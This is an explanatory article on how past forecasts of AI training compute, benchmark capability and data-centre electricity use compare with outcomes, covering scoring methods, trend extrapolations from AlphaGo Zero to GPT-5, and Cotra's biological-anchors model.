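# How accurate forecasts of AI compute, capability and energy use have been, and what scenario sets leave out

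## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) predict how large AI systems will become, what they will be able to do, and how much electricity they will use. Utilities use them to plan power stations, companies to plan chip purchases, and governments to plan rules. Forecasters mostly extend a past trend, multiply several growth rates together, ask people for their judgement, add up equipment, or write a detailed story of the coming years. Many of the dates they named have now passed, so their forecasts for those dates can be compared with what happened.

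The forecasts mostly concern three quantities. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Capability is measured by a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, or by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Electricity use is the yearly consumption of data centres in terawatt-hours (TWh). AI still accounts for less than half of that consumption.

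### How well anyone knows the outcomes

Scoring a forecast means comparing it with the outcome, and for two of the three quantities the outcome is itself an estimate by outsiders.

Most developers of well-known commercial models do not disclose training compute, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) noted, so third parties estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a public database of AI models, explains how. If the model's design and the amount of training data are public, Epoch counts the operations, which for the usual kind of language model come to about 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data. If only the hardware is public, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak achieved during the run (typically 30–50%). For the image model ImageGPT, for example, the developer reported roughly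 2,500 chip-days. Epoch assumed a number format, which fixes the peak speed at 125 trillion operations a second, and 30% utilisation, which gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

When even the hardware is secret, Epoch can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to reach similar scores. These estimates already assume that compute and scores are related, so they are useless for testing whether compute predicts scores, and Epoch tells users to exclude them from such tests.

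Epoch attaches a 90% range to each compute estimate: a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. GPT-4's estimate is "speculative" because it rests on secondhand reports. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, covers 62 systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026. Costa picked the systems by hand, so these shares describe only his sample.

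Capability is easier to observe, since anyone with access to a model can test it. The score still depends on the version of the test, the tools the model may use and the computing budget it gets while answering, and revising a test can make later scores incomparable with earlier ones. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that scores can hardly rise further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by staff, gives the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test came out in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, against roughly 90% for human experts. Many later models scored in the high 80s. A forecast of MMLU scores for those later years would have been easy to get right but not very informative.

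Total data-centre electricity use has to be estimated because it is not metered directly. In *Data Centre Energy Use*, Kamiya and Coroamă (2025) reviewed more than 100 publications and found that even the global studies they rated "high" in quality gave estimates ranging from 210 to 440 TWh for 2023. By adding company data from 60 large operators, they narrowed the range to 300–380 TWh. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, puts 2024 use at about 415 TWh in *Energy demand from AI*, but warns of "substantial uncertainty" about present consumption too. The two estimates are compatible, since growth of 12%, the IEA's average annual rate for recent years, would raise the narrower 2023 range to roughly 335–425 TWh in 2024.

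Government statistics may eventually help. In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) launched pilot surveys in three regions, where EIA (2026) had identified 196 companies that run data centres. The pilots are voluntary and ask each company about as few as one site, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out. EIA's administrator described them in a letter as a step towards a mandatory national survey, and the agency planned pilots in at least three more states.

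Uncertainty about the outcome limits how precisely any forecast can be scored. If the outcome is known only to within a factor of 3, a forecast that differs from the best estimate by a factor of 2 may be exactly right.

### Forecast, projection and scenario

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, with or without a probability. A projection is a model's estimate of what will happen if its stated assumptions hold, without a claim that they will. A scenario is a description of one possible future, usually published as part of a set and without a probability.

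Climate scientists carefully distinguish predictions from projections. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines a prediction as an estimate of how the climate will actually evolve, and a projection as the simulated response to an assumed path of emissions. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms* reproduces these definitions. Writers on AI are less careful about the distinction, and their readers even less so. A projection published with a disclaimer can end up in a newspaper as a forecast.

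A forecast that names a number is wrong by the distance between that number and the outcome. If a forecast instead gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1, no single event can refute it, but a run of events can.

A projection can miss because its assumptions fail or because the model turns correct assumptions into wrong results. The Annual Energy Outlook from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) shows both. EIA's *AEO2025 narrative* describes the results as "not predictions of what will happen", but the agency regularly compares them with events. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) explains that the Reference case keeps current laws unchanged and lets tax credits expire on schedule. Congress extended the wind and solar credits several times, and generation from both exceeded the projections. The current-law assumption accounts for part of that miss, but not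 for the part caused by the rapid fall in wind and solar costs.

"It was only a projection" can be a fair explanation of why a number missed, but it doesn't change the size of the error. It is sensible to score a projection as if it were a forecast, then look for the assumption that failed, if one did.

Scenarios have to be tested as a set, and the set fails if the outcome falls outside the range it covers. The IEA's Base Case has data centres using about 945 TWh in 2030. Its three sensitivity cases reach more than 1,700 TWh (Lift-Off, with faster adoption of AI), about 970 TWh (High Efficiency) and about 700 TWh (Headwinds, with slower adoption and local bottlenecks) by 2035. At most one of the four can come true, so the others should not be counted as errors. The Annual Energy Outlook's scenarios did fail as a set in some years, when US natural gas production exceeded even the projections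 in the High Oil and Gas Supply case, which assumed faster development of the resource. Authors can also cause such a failure by pruning, which means removing futures that they judge implausible or redundant.

Some publications mix the types in one chart. Epoch AI extrapolated the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, drew 80% intervals around the result, and added a "conservative" and an "aggressive" scenario. The intervals cover only uncertainty in inputs that the scenarios share, such as hardware price-performance and the length of training runs. An outcome outside the central interval might still fall inside the aggressive one, and it would be a miss only for a reader who took the central interval to be the forecast.

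### Scoring a single number

For quantities that grow by multiples, the natural measure is the factor error, the forecast divided by the outcome:

$$F = \frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{outcome}}$$

F is the forecast divided by the actual value, so F = 2 means the forecast was twice the actual value and F = 0.5 means it was half. These two errors are the same size on a logarithmic scale (log₁₀ F = +0.30 and −0.30), but as percentages they are +100% and −50%. The average of log F over many forecasts gives the direction of the bias, and the average of its absolute value gives the typical size of a miss. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so errors in forecasting them are better measured in percentage points.

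The more slowly a quantity grows, the further off in time a forecast is for the same factor of error. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of 3 is about nine and a half months off if the quantity grows fourfold a year, and almost eight years off if it grows 15% a year, the rate in the IEA's Base Case.

Errors in growth rates compound. Suppose a forecaster starts from the right value and assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year when the true rate is fourfold. After t years the factor error is

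$$F = \left(\frac{5}{4}\right)^t$$

The forecast is off by a factor of 1.25 after one year, about 3 after five and about 9 after ten, because the same error in the growth rate compounds every year. The error is smaller when growth is slow. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that demand rose 17% that year. Someone who assumed 15% a year when the actual rate was 17% would be only about 10% too low after six years. Kamiya and Coroamă nonetheless advise energy modellers against projecting more than five years ahead.

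A wrong starting value also multiplies the forecast, but only once. If the estimate of the present level is three times too high, the forecast is three times too high from the first day. Predicting fivefold annual growth when actual growth is fourfold takes about five years to produce an error that large.

### Scoring intervals and probabilities

Many forecasters give a range instead of a single number, such as a 90% interval, which they expect to contain the outcome nine times in ten. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals should have coverage near 90%. Forecasters can raise coverage just by widening their intervals, since a range from one to a billion would contain nearly every outcome, so coverage is informative only when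 considered together with interval width.

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over N questions:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect Brier score is 0, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. One who answers 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

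Forecasters minimize their expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q. The second term depends only on the question. A forecaster who knows the exact chance would average 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance and 0.25 on coin tosses. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, and a low score may only mean that the questions were easy.

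### Short records and shared errors

A handful of results gives limited evidence about whether a forecaster is calibrated. If only six of ten independent 90% intervals contain the outcome, that is decent evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 1.3% of the time. Eight out of ten is almost no evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would get eight or fewer about 26% of the time. Good results are no more conclusive, since a forecaster whose "90%" intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time would still get nine or ten out of ten in about 15% of such records.

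These figures assume that the forecasts are independent, which AI forecasts seldom are. Suppose the ten intervals fall into two groups of five, and the forecasts in each group all succeed or all fail together because they depend on the same development. A calibrated forecaster then gets six or fewer hits whenever either group fails, which happens 19% of the time instead of 1.3%, so such a record is much weaker evidence of poor calibration. Similarly, ten hits that all depend on chip spending staying high are closer to one hit as evidence of good calibration.

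There are many such common causes. Growth in compute and investment raises scores on many benchmarks at once, so a forecaster who underestimates it will be too low on all of them. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlate. Measurements can also share a source. In Costa's sample, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from one programme, the time-horizon tests of the research organisation METR, so any flaw in METR's tasks would affect all 52. He estimates that the whole collection is equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources.

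Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, an observation about the pace of chip improvement that the semiconductor industry adopted as a planning target. Gordon Moore thought it had become more or less self-fulfilling. Such a forecast is still accurate, but its success is weak evidence that the same method would work where nobody is planning around the forecast.

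Skill at forecasting one kind of question does not automatically carry over to another. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. They count no resolved forecasts on the vaguest question of all, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level).

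### What has to be fixed in advance

Resolving a forecast means settling it by a stated rule once the outcome is known. The rule has to name the source, the version and the date. "Data centres will use 400 TWh in 2024" could be right or wrong depending on whose estimate is used, and "a model will score 90%" doesn't specify the version of the test or how many attempts the model gets. Costa recommends that forecasters also state the exact model, its tools and its computing budget, and decide in advance how to test the forecasting method on past data.

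The starting value needs the same treatment, because statisticians revise historical data. Charts in the Annual Energy Outlook retrospective show gaps between the historical line and the start of some old projections, partly because the agency later updated the historical data. Someone who scores an old projection against the revised data without knowing its starting value will mistake the revision for a forecasting error.

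People rightly update their forecasts, but afterwards they tend to remember the version that came closest. Only a dated record of each version shows what they expected before the outcome was known.

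## Extending the trend in training compute

To forecast training compute by extending a trend, a forecaster chooses which models count as the frontier, estimates the FLOP used to train each one, fits a straight line to the logarithms of the estimates, and continues the line to a later date. The line is

$$\log_{10} C(t) = a + bt$$

where C is training compute, t is time in years and b is the slope. Compute then grows by a factor of 10ᵇ a year and doubles every 12 × 0.301/b months. A slope of 0.6 means roughly fourfold growth a year, or a doubling every six months.

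Published doubling times for training compute in the deep-learning period range from about three months to more than two years, or from roughly 16-fold to 1.4-fold growth a year. The estimates differ mostly because analysts included different models and years.

### How the choice of models changes the slope

OpenAI's 2018 *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually cited as *AI and Compute*, covers well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017. OpenAI estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months.

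OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right within a factor of 2 or 3, and errors of that size hardly change the doubling time when growth is this fast. If the AlphaGo Zero figure were three times too high, the doubling time between the two systems would be about 3.7 months.

The choice of models matters much more. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems and separated "large-scale" models, those with far more compute than others of similar date, from the rest. In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates and defined the frontier more simply, as models in the top 10 by training compute when they came out. The two studies' fits give the following slopes.

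| Models included | Period | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2012–2017 | 3.7 | 9.5× |
| All except large-scale | 2012–2017 | 4.5 | 6.3× |
| Large-scale only | 2015–2017 | 3.0 | 16× |
| Large-scale only | Dec 2017–Feb 2022 | 8.7 | 2.6× |
| Large-scale only | Sept 2015–Feb 2022 | 9.9 | 2.3× |
| All | 2012–Feb 2022 | 5.7 | 4.3× |
| Top 10 at release (Epoch AI) | 2010–May 2024 | 5.0 | 5.3× |
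| Top 10, with two AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 7.0 | 3.3× |
| Top 10, without them | 2018–May 2024 | 5.8 | 4.2× |

Some choices have little effect on the estimated doubling time. Starting the deep-learning period in 2010 instead of 2012 changes it by a tenth of a month. Sevilla and colleagues picked the large-scale models by eye and then set a numerical threshold to match, but a looser threshold that admitted 32 models instead of 20 only raised the doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

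The estimated growth rate depends on the end date of the data. Training compute for large-scale models doubled every 3.0 months up to the end of 2017 and every 8.7 months afterwards. The 3.0-month figure is based on seven systems.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master account for much of this. Epoch leaves both out of its preferred fit because, unlike other models, they used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. That is reasonable, but it was easier to justify in 2024 than in 2018, when a forecaster studying the largest training runs would have had to exclude the largest one in the world.

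Epoch recommends 4–5× a year as the summary of recent growth in training compute and as the baseline for forecasts. Several of its fits give rates in that range, including separate ones for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The fit for all notable language models since mid-2017 gives 9.5× a year, but Epoch attributes this to language models catching up from a low starting point. After they reached the frontier, around mid-2020, training compute for the largest ones grew about 5× a year.

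### From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 65 months after AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov that puts this at only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, so AlphaGo Zero used about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Doubling that every 3.4 months gives a forecast for March 2023 of

$$2.1 \times 10^{23} \times 2^{65/3.4} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29} \text{ FLOP}$$

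Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the forecast is about 6,000 times too high. OpenAI also described the trend as "roughly a factor of 10 each year", and at that rate the forecast would be about 2,700 times too high. Epoch's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction, but the forecast would still be far too high.

Growth in training compute fell below the trend almost immediately. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, compute grew 1.5-fold, while the 2018 trend implied growth of more than 500-fold. OpenAI had warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, though it also thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

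AlphaGo Zero raises this forecast in two ways. It makes the fitted line steeper, because it is the highest point and comes near the end, and it raises every later value, because the extension starts from it. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew a line with the same 3.4-month doubling time at a lower level, about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the day OpenAI released GPT-3. Extending that line to March 2023 gives 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 80 times too high. Starting from AlphaGo Zero therefore accounts for a factor of about 75 in the original error, and the remaining factor of 80 comes from the slope and from the level of Lohn and Musser's line.

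Slower slopes give very different results depending on where they start, as the factor errors (F) for GPT-4 show.

| Growth assumed | Forecast from AlphaGo Zero (FLOP) | F | Forecast from GPT-3 (FLOP) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 6,000 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 14 |
| 5× a year | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 64 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 |
| Doubling every 5.7 months | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 28 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 |
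| 4× a year | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Doubling every 9.9 months | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.16 |

Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero with a 9.9-month doubling time gives exactly GPT-4's compute. The match is mostly luck, because the starting point was too high and the slope was too low for the growth that followed, and the two errors cancelled. A forecaster in 2017 also couldn't have used this slope, which Sevilla and colleagues fitted to data up to February 2022. A fairer test starts in early 2022, where their data end. Their large-scale trend was then at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and 13 more months of growth takes it to 2 × 10²⁴, a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Part of that gap is expected, since the trend line runs through the middle of the large-scale models and GPT-4 was larger than all its predecessors.

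The good results from extending GPT-3's compute at 4× and 5× a year also rely on hindsight, because Epoch fitted those rates to data that include GPT-4. Epoch also reports the rates it would have found using only data from before GPT-3, which are 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. Those rates give a range of roughly 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023. The range contains GPT-4, but after less than three years its top is almost nine times its bottom. This range is probably the best guide to how well a careful forecaster could have done in 2020.

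### From GPT-4 into 2025

If training compute had grown 5× a year from GPT-4, the largest models would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in March 2024. The first model above that level in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released 11 months later, in February 2025. The forecast for that date was 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Because Grok-3 used more than 10²⁶, the forecast was too high by at most a factor of 4.4.

Growth was uneven. Google's Gemini Ultra reached an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, close to the trend line. The largest model of 2024 in Epoch's database was GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the record stood for more than a year. At the end of 2024 the forecast was about seven times too high, but two months later the error had shrunk considerably. Because the record rises in jumps, the measured error depends on whether the forecast is scored just before or just after one.

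GPT-4.5, also released in February 2025, is harder to compare with the trend. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying the company was "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant ten times GPT-4's training compute, GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the 5× line was at a little over twice that amount.

### Counting models above a threshold

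Regulators need to know how many models will exceed a given compute threshold, as well as how large the largest will be. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above each threshold to 2028.

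They first project the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1× a year in the median case. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4×, from a forecast of chip supply and use, and 6.3×, the past growth in total training compute, with three times as much weight on the lower figure. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest model of each year takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute. They divide the compute among size classes following the 2017–2023 pattern, in which a class of models ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total. Finally, they draw models at random from each class until its compute is used up, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

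| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP: median (90% interval) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The allocation pattern explains how these numbers grow. If each class of models ten times larger gets ten times the compute, and each model in it also needs ten times the compute, every class contains about the same number of models. Consistent with this, Kumar and Manning find a steady 14–16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. As the largest model moves further above a fixed threshold, there are more classes between the two, so each year adds more models above the threshold than the year before.

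In April 2025 Kumar and Manning cited counts of about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 2 above 10²⁶. Both counts are close to a straight line between their median forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, but the counts date from the month of publication, so they hardly test the forecast. Kumar and Manning also ran their model on 2020–2023, and all 12 counts for the absolute thresholds fell inside the 90% intervals. However, they had fitted the model to those same years, and in four of the 12 cases both the interval and the count were zero.

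Epoch separately projects around 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure falls within Kumar and Manning's interval of 12–38. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both projections extend trends from Epoch's data, so they could easily share the same error.

The assumed training share is a weak point. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to training runs or serving users. If other developers work the same way, 40% is too high a share for training released models.

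The forecast will also be hard to check. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes Aramco Metabrain at 1.1 × 10²⁵, which would drop off the list if its true compute were 10% lower. It also includes Claude 3 Opus, whose compute Epoch inferred from its benchmark scores. Many closed models have no estimate. If the 2028 count is below 103, it may be unclear whether developers trained fewer large models or just disclosed fewer.

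### GPT-5 and the end of the public record

Each new numbered GPT model used to be about 100 times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data) to continue the pattern. If training compute had grown 5× a year from GPT-4 until GPT-5's release in August 2025, it would have reached nearly the same number, 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

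GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. Post-training follows pretraining, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward successful attempts. Developers also use more compute for inference (running a finished model) by letting the model work longer on each answer. Epoch's Josh You, quoted in *Transformer*, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic.

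How much this undermines a forecast depends on what was being predicted. Training compute includes reinforcement learning but not inference, so forecasters who used it to predict overall AI spending or capability left out the contribution of inference. Those who extended the trend to predict the size of OpenAI's next flagship model got the direction of change wrong. Forecasts of the largest training run by any developer are unaffected, because a smaller run doesn't change the maximum.

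OpenAI's total compute kept growing in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the company's disclosed data-centre capacity into the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about fourfold growth a year, close to the old trend in training runs. Epoch also notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The 4–5× trend may well have continued since then, but outsiders can't currently show that it did.

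### When growth has to slow

People questioned the 2018 trend from the start. Within two months, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* what would follow if experiments kept growing so fast. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser gave the most detailed answer, which described three limits: money, chips, and the difficulty of splitting one training run across many processors.

The argument about money is simple arithmetic. If the largest run costs K today, compute grows by a factor g a year and compute per dollar by a factor p, the cost reaches a ceiling B after

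$$t = \frac{\ln(B/K)}{\ln(g/p)}$$

years. At the 2018 growth rate, costs rise about tenfold a year, so even large errors in B or K move the date very little. Lohn and Musser's line passed the cost of finding the Higgs boson ($13 billion) in May 2023, the equivalent of the Apollo programme's peak annual share of US output ($450 billion) in October 2024, and the whole of US GDP in June 2026. Letting compute per dollar double every two years delayed the last date by only 11 months. Their chip estimate gave a similar answer: by the end of 2025, a single model would need every data-centre accelerator for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and might already have broken.

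They were right about that trend. It implied a model of just over a million petaFLOPS-days (about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP) by the end of 2021, and Grok-3 was the first to exceed that, more than three years later. They were less successful in inferring that progress would have to rely less on compute and more on efficiency and specialised applications. Compute growth settled at a slower but still very fast rate. If compute grows fourfold a year from GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train, and prices stay constant, the cost of training a model does not reach the Apollo-sized budget until about September 2028.

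Their one specific estimate for a future model was fairly close. They defined GPT-4 as a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days (3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP), about twice Epoch's later estimate for the real GPT-4.

The third limit was the number of processors a model could be spread over. Lohn and Musser reported that some experts doubted developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more, but this turned out to be an engineering problem. According to Tootoonchian, OpenAI could not find enough compute for GPT-4.5 in one cluster, so it trained the model across several.

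By 2024 forecasters were more optimistic. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, judged that effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, could reach about a million times GPT-4's level with private money alone and within expected cost and hardware limits. That year Epoch AI listed data, investment, power and chip production as possible obstacles. In its summary of a later report, *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch described the potential bottlenecks as "likely to be surmountable".

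So far, companies have kept spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Chips have been a tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on production in 2025. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, well short of fourfold growth.

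A company can grow faster than the chip supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will reach about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It expects growth in compute to slow within a few years but not stop suddenly, because even constant spending would keep adding chips.

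## Models that build a forecast from several growth rates

Extending the trend in training compute gives a forecast of how many operations will be used in training, but not of when AI will be able to do a particular kind of work. Some forecasters try to predict that date by estimating how fast spending on training grows, how fast computation gets cheaper and how fast algorithms improve. They multiply the three rates to forecast effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. In an example from the funder Open Philanthropy, one FLOP in 2025 does the work of ten FLOP with 2020 software. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson built the two best-known models of this kind for Open Philanthropy.

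### From growth rates to a date

Suppose that spending on the largest training run grows by a factor s a year, operations per dollar by p, and algorithmic efficiency by a. If effective compute starts at E₀, then after t years it is

$$E(t) = E_0 \, (s\,p\,a)^t$$

and it reaches a threshold T after

$$t^* = \frac{\log(T/E_0)}{\log(s\,p\,a)}$$

years. T is the amount of effective compute that the forecaster thinks would be enough to train the AI in question.

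Nobody has measured T, so every model of this type contains a guess about it. Cotra based hers on biology. Epoch AI built a related model, the Direct Approach, which estimates T by extrapolating a scaling law (a fitted relation between compute and a model's error rate). Epoch AI describes the resulting values as "illustrative and highly speculative guesses".

An error in the compute threshold shifts the forecast date more when effective compute grows slowly. If effective compute grows 10.7× a year, raising the threshold a thousandfold delays the date by about three years. If spending stops growing and only prices and algorithms improve, by 30% a year each, the same change delays it by 13 years. Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes in the biological estimates can shift Cotra's date by decades. By this arithmetic, a shift that large requires either slow growth or a change of many orders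 of magnitude.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. She treated compute as the key bottleneck, which let her work with a concrete quantity, according to Epoch AI's visual summary.

She weighted several guesses for the threshold, all drawn from biology. One was the total computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history. Others started from the human brain and varied the length of task the AI would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. The middle of her range was roughly twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute.

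Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, compared Cotra's inputs with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using figures from Epoch AI and a 2025 report card by John Crox. Cotra was close on both spending and the price of computation, so in 2020 she more or less predicted the data-centre boom that followed. She left out the growing length of training runs, a small omission. Her large error was on algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year and Epoch later estimated at about 200%.

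| Input | Cotra, growth per year | Later estimate | Shortfall after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8× | 3.6× | 3.5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× | 65-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | 230-fold |

Alexander gives the figures for effective compute and algorithms, and dividing the first by the second gives the growth rates of physical compute. The later rate of 3.6× is a little below the 4–5× that Epoch finds by fitting training compute directly.

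The 65-fold shortfall comes from compounding the ratio of the two rates:

$$\left(\frac{3.0}{1.3}\right)^5 \approx 65$$

The error is a factor of 2.3 in the first year, which is smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of a single model's compute. After five years, it is about as large as the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, according to Epoch's estimates.

In the formula above, 3.6× annual growth takes about 22 years to cover twelve orders of magnitude, and 10.7× takes about 12 years. Counting from 2020, the faster growth moves the date from 2042 to 2032. Cotra's own date was later than 2042 because her model, unlike the formula, did not assume a single threshold and constant growth.

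### Where the 30% came from

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model. The 2019 model needed 44 times less, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra's second source was Katja Grace's 2013 study of progress in six fields, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

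Cotra then chose a slower rate than the paper's, for two reasons. Researchers can't optimise directly for transformative AI as they can for a narrow test like image recognition, because nobody has built such a system to test against. Transformative AI might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that she had spent less time on this input than on the other three.

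Growth of 30% a year corresponds to halving every 32 months, so she roughly doubled the paper's halving time of 16 months. With the paper's figure, her forecast would have shown algorithmic efficiency growing about 13-fold in five years instead of 3.7-fold. The later estimate gives 243-fold growth. Her adjustment accounts for a factor of about 3.6 in the error, and the remaining factor of 18 comes from the paper's rate.

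Alexander attributes most of the error to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the big efficiency gains. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be an order of magnitude faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra's argument about narrow tests implied the opposite.

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained early on that the algorithmic forecast depended on one paper about image classifiers. About two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn, now of the safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also criticised her for entering quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of distributions, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander considers current.

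### How uncertain algorithmic progress still is

Researchers infer algorithmic progress from the rise in capability that extra compute doesn't explain, so they first need to know how much extra compute raises capability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to put all the models on one capability scale. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

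$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where k is the gain from additional compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

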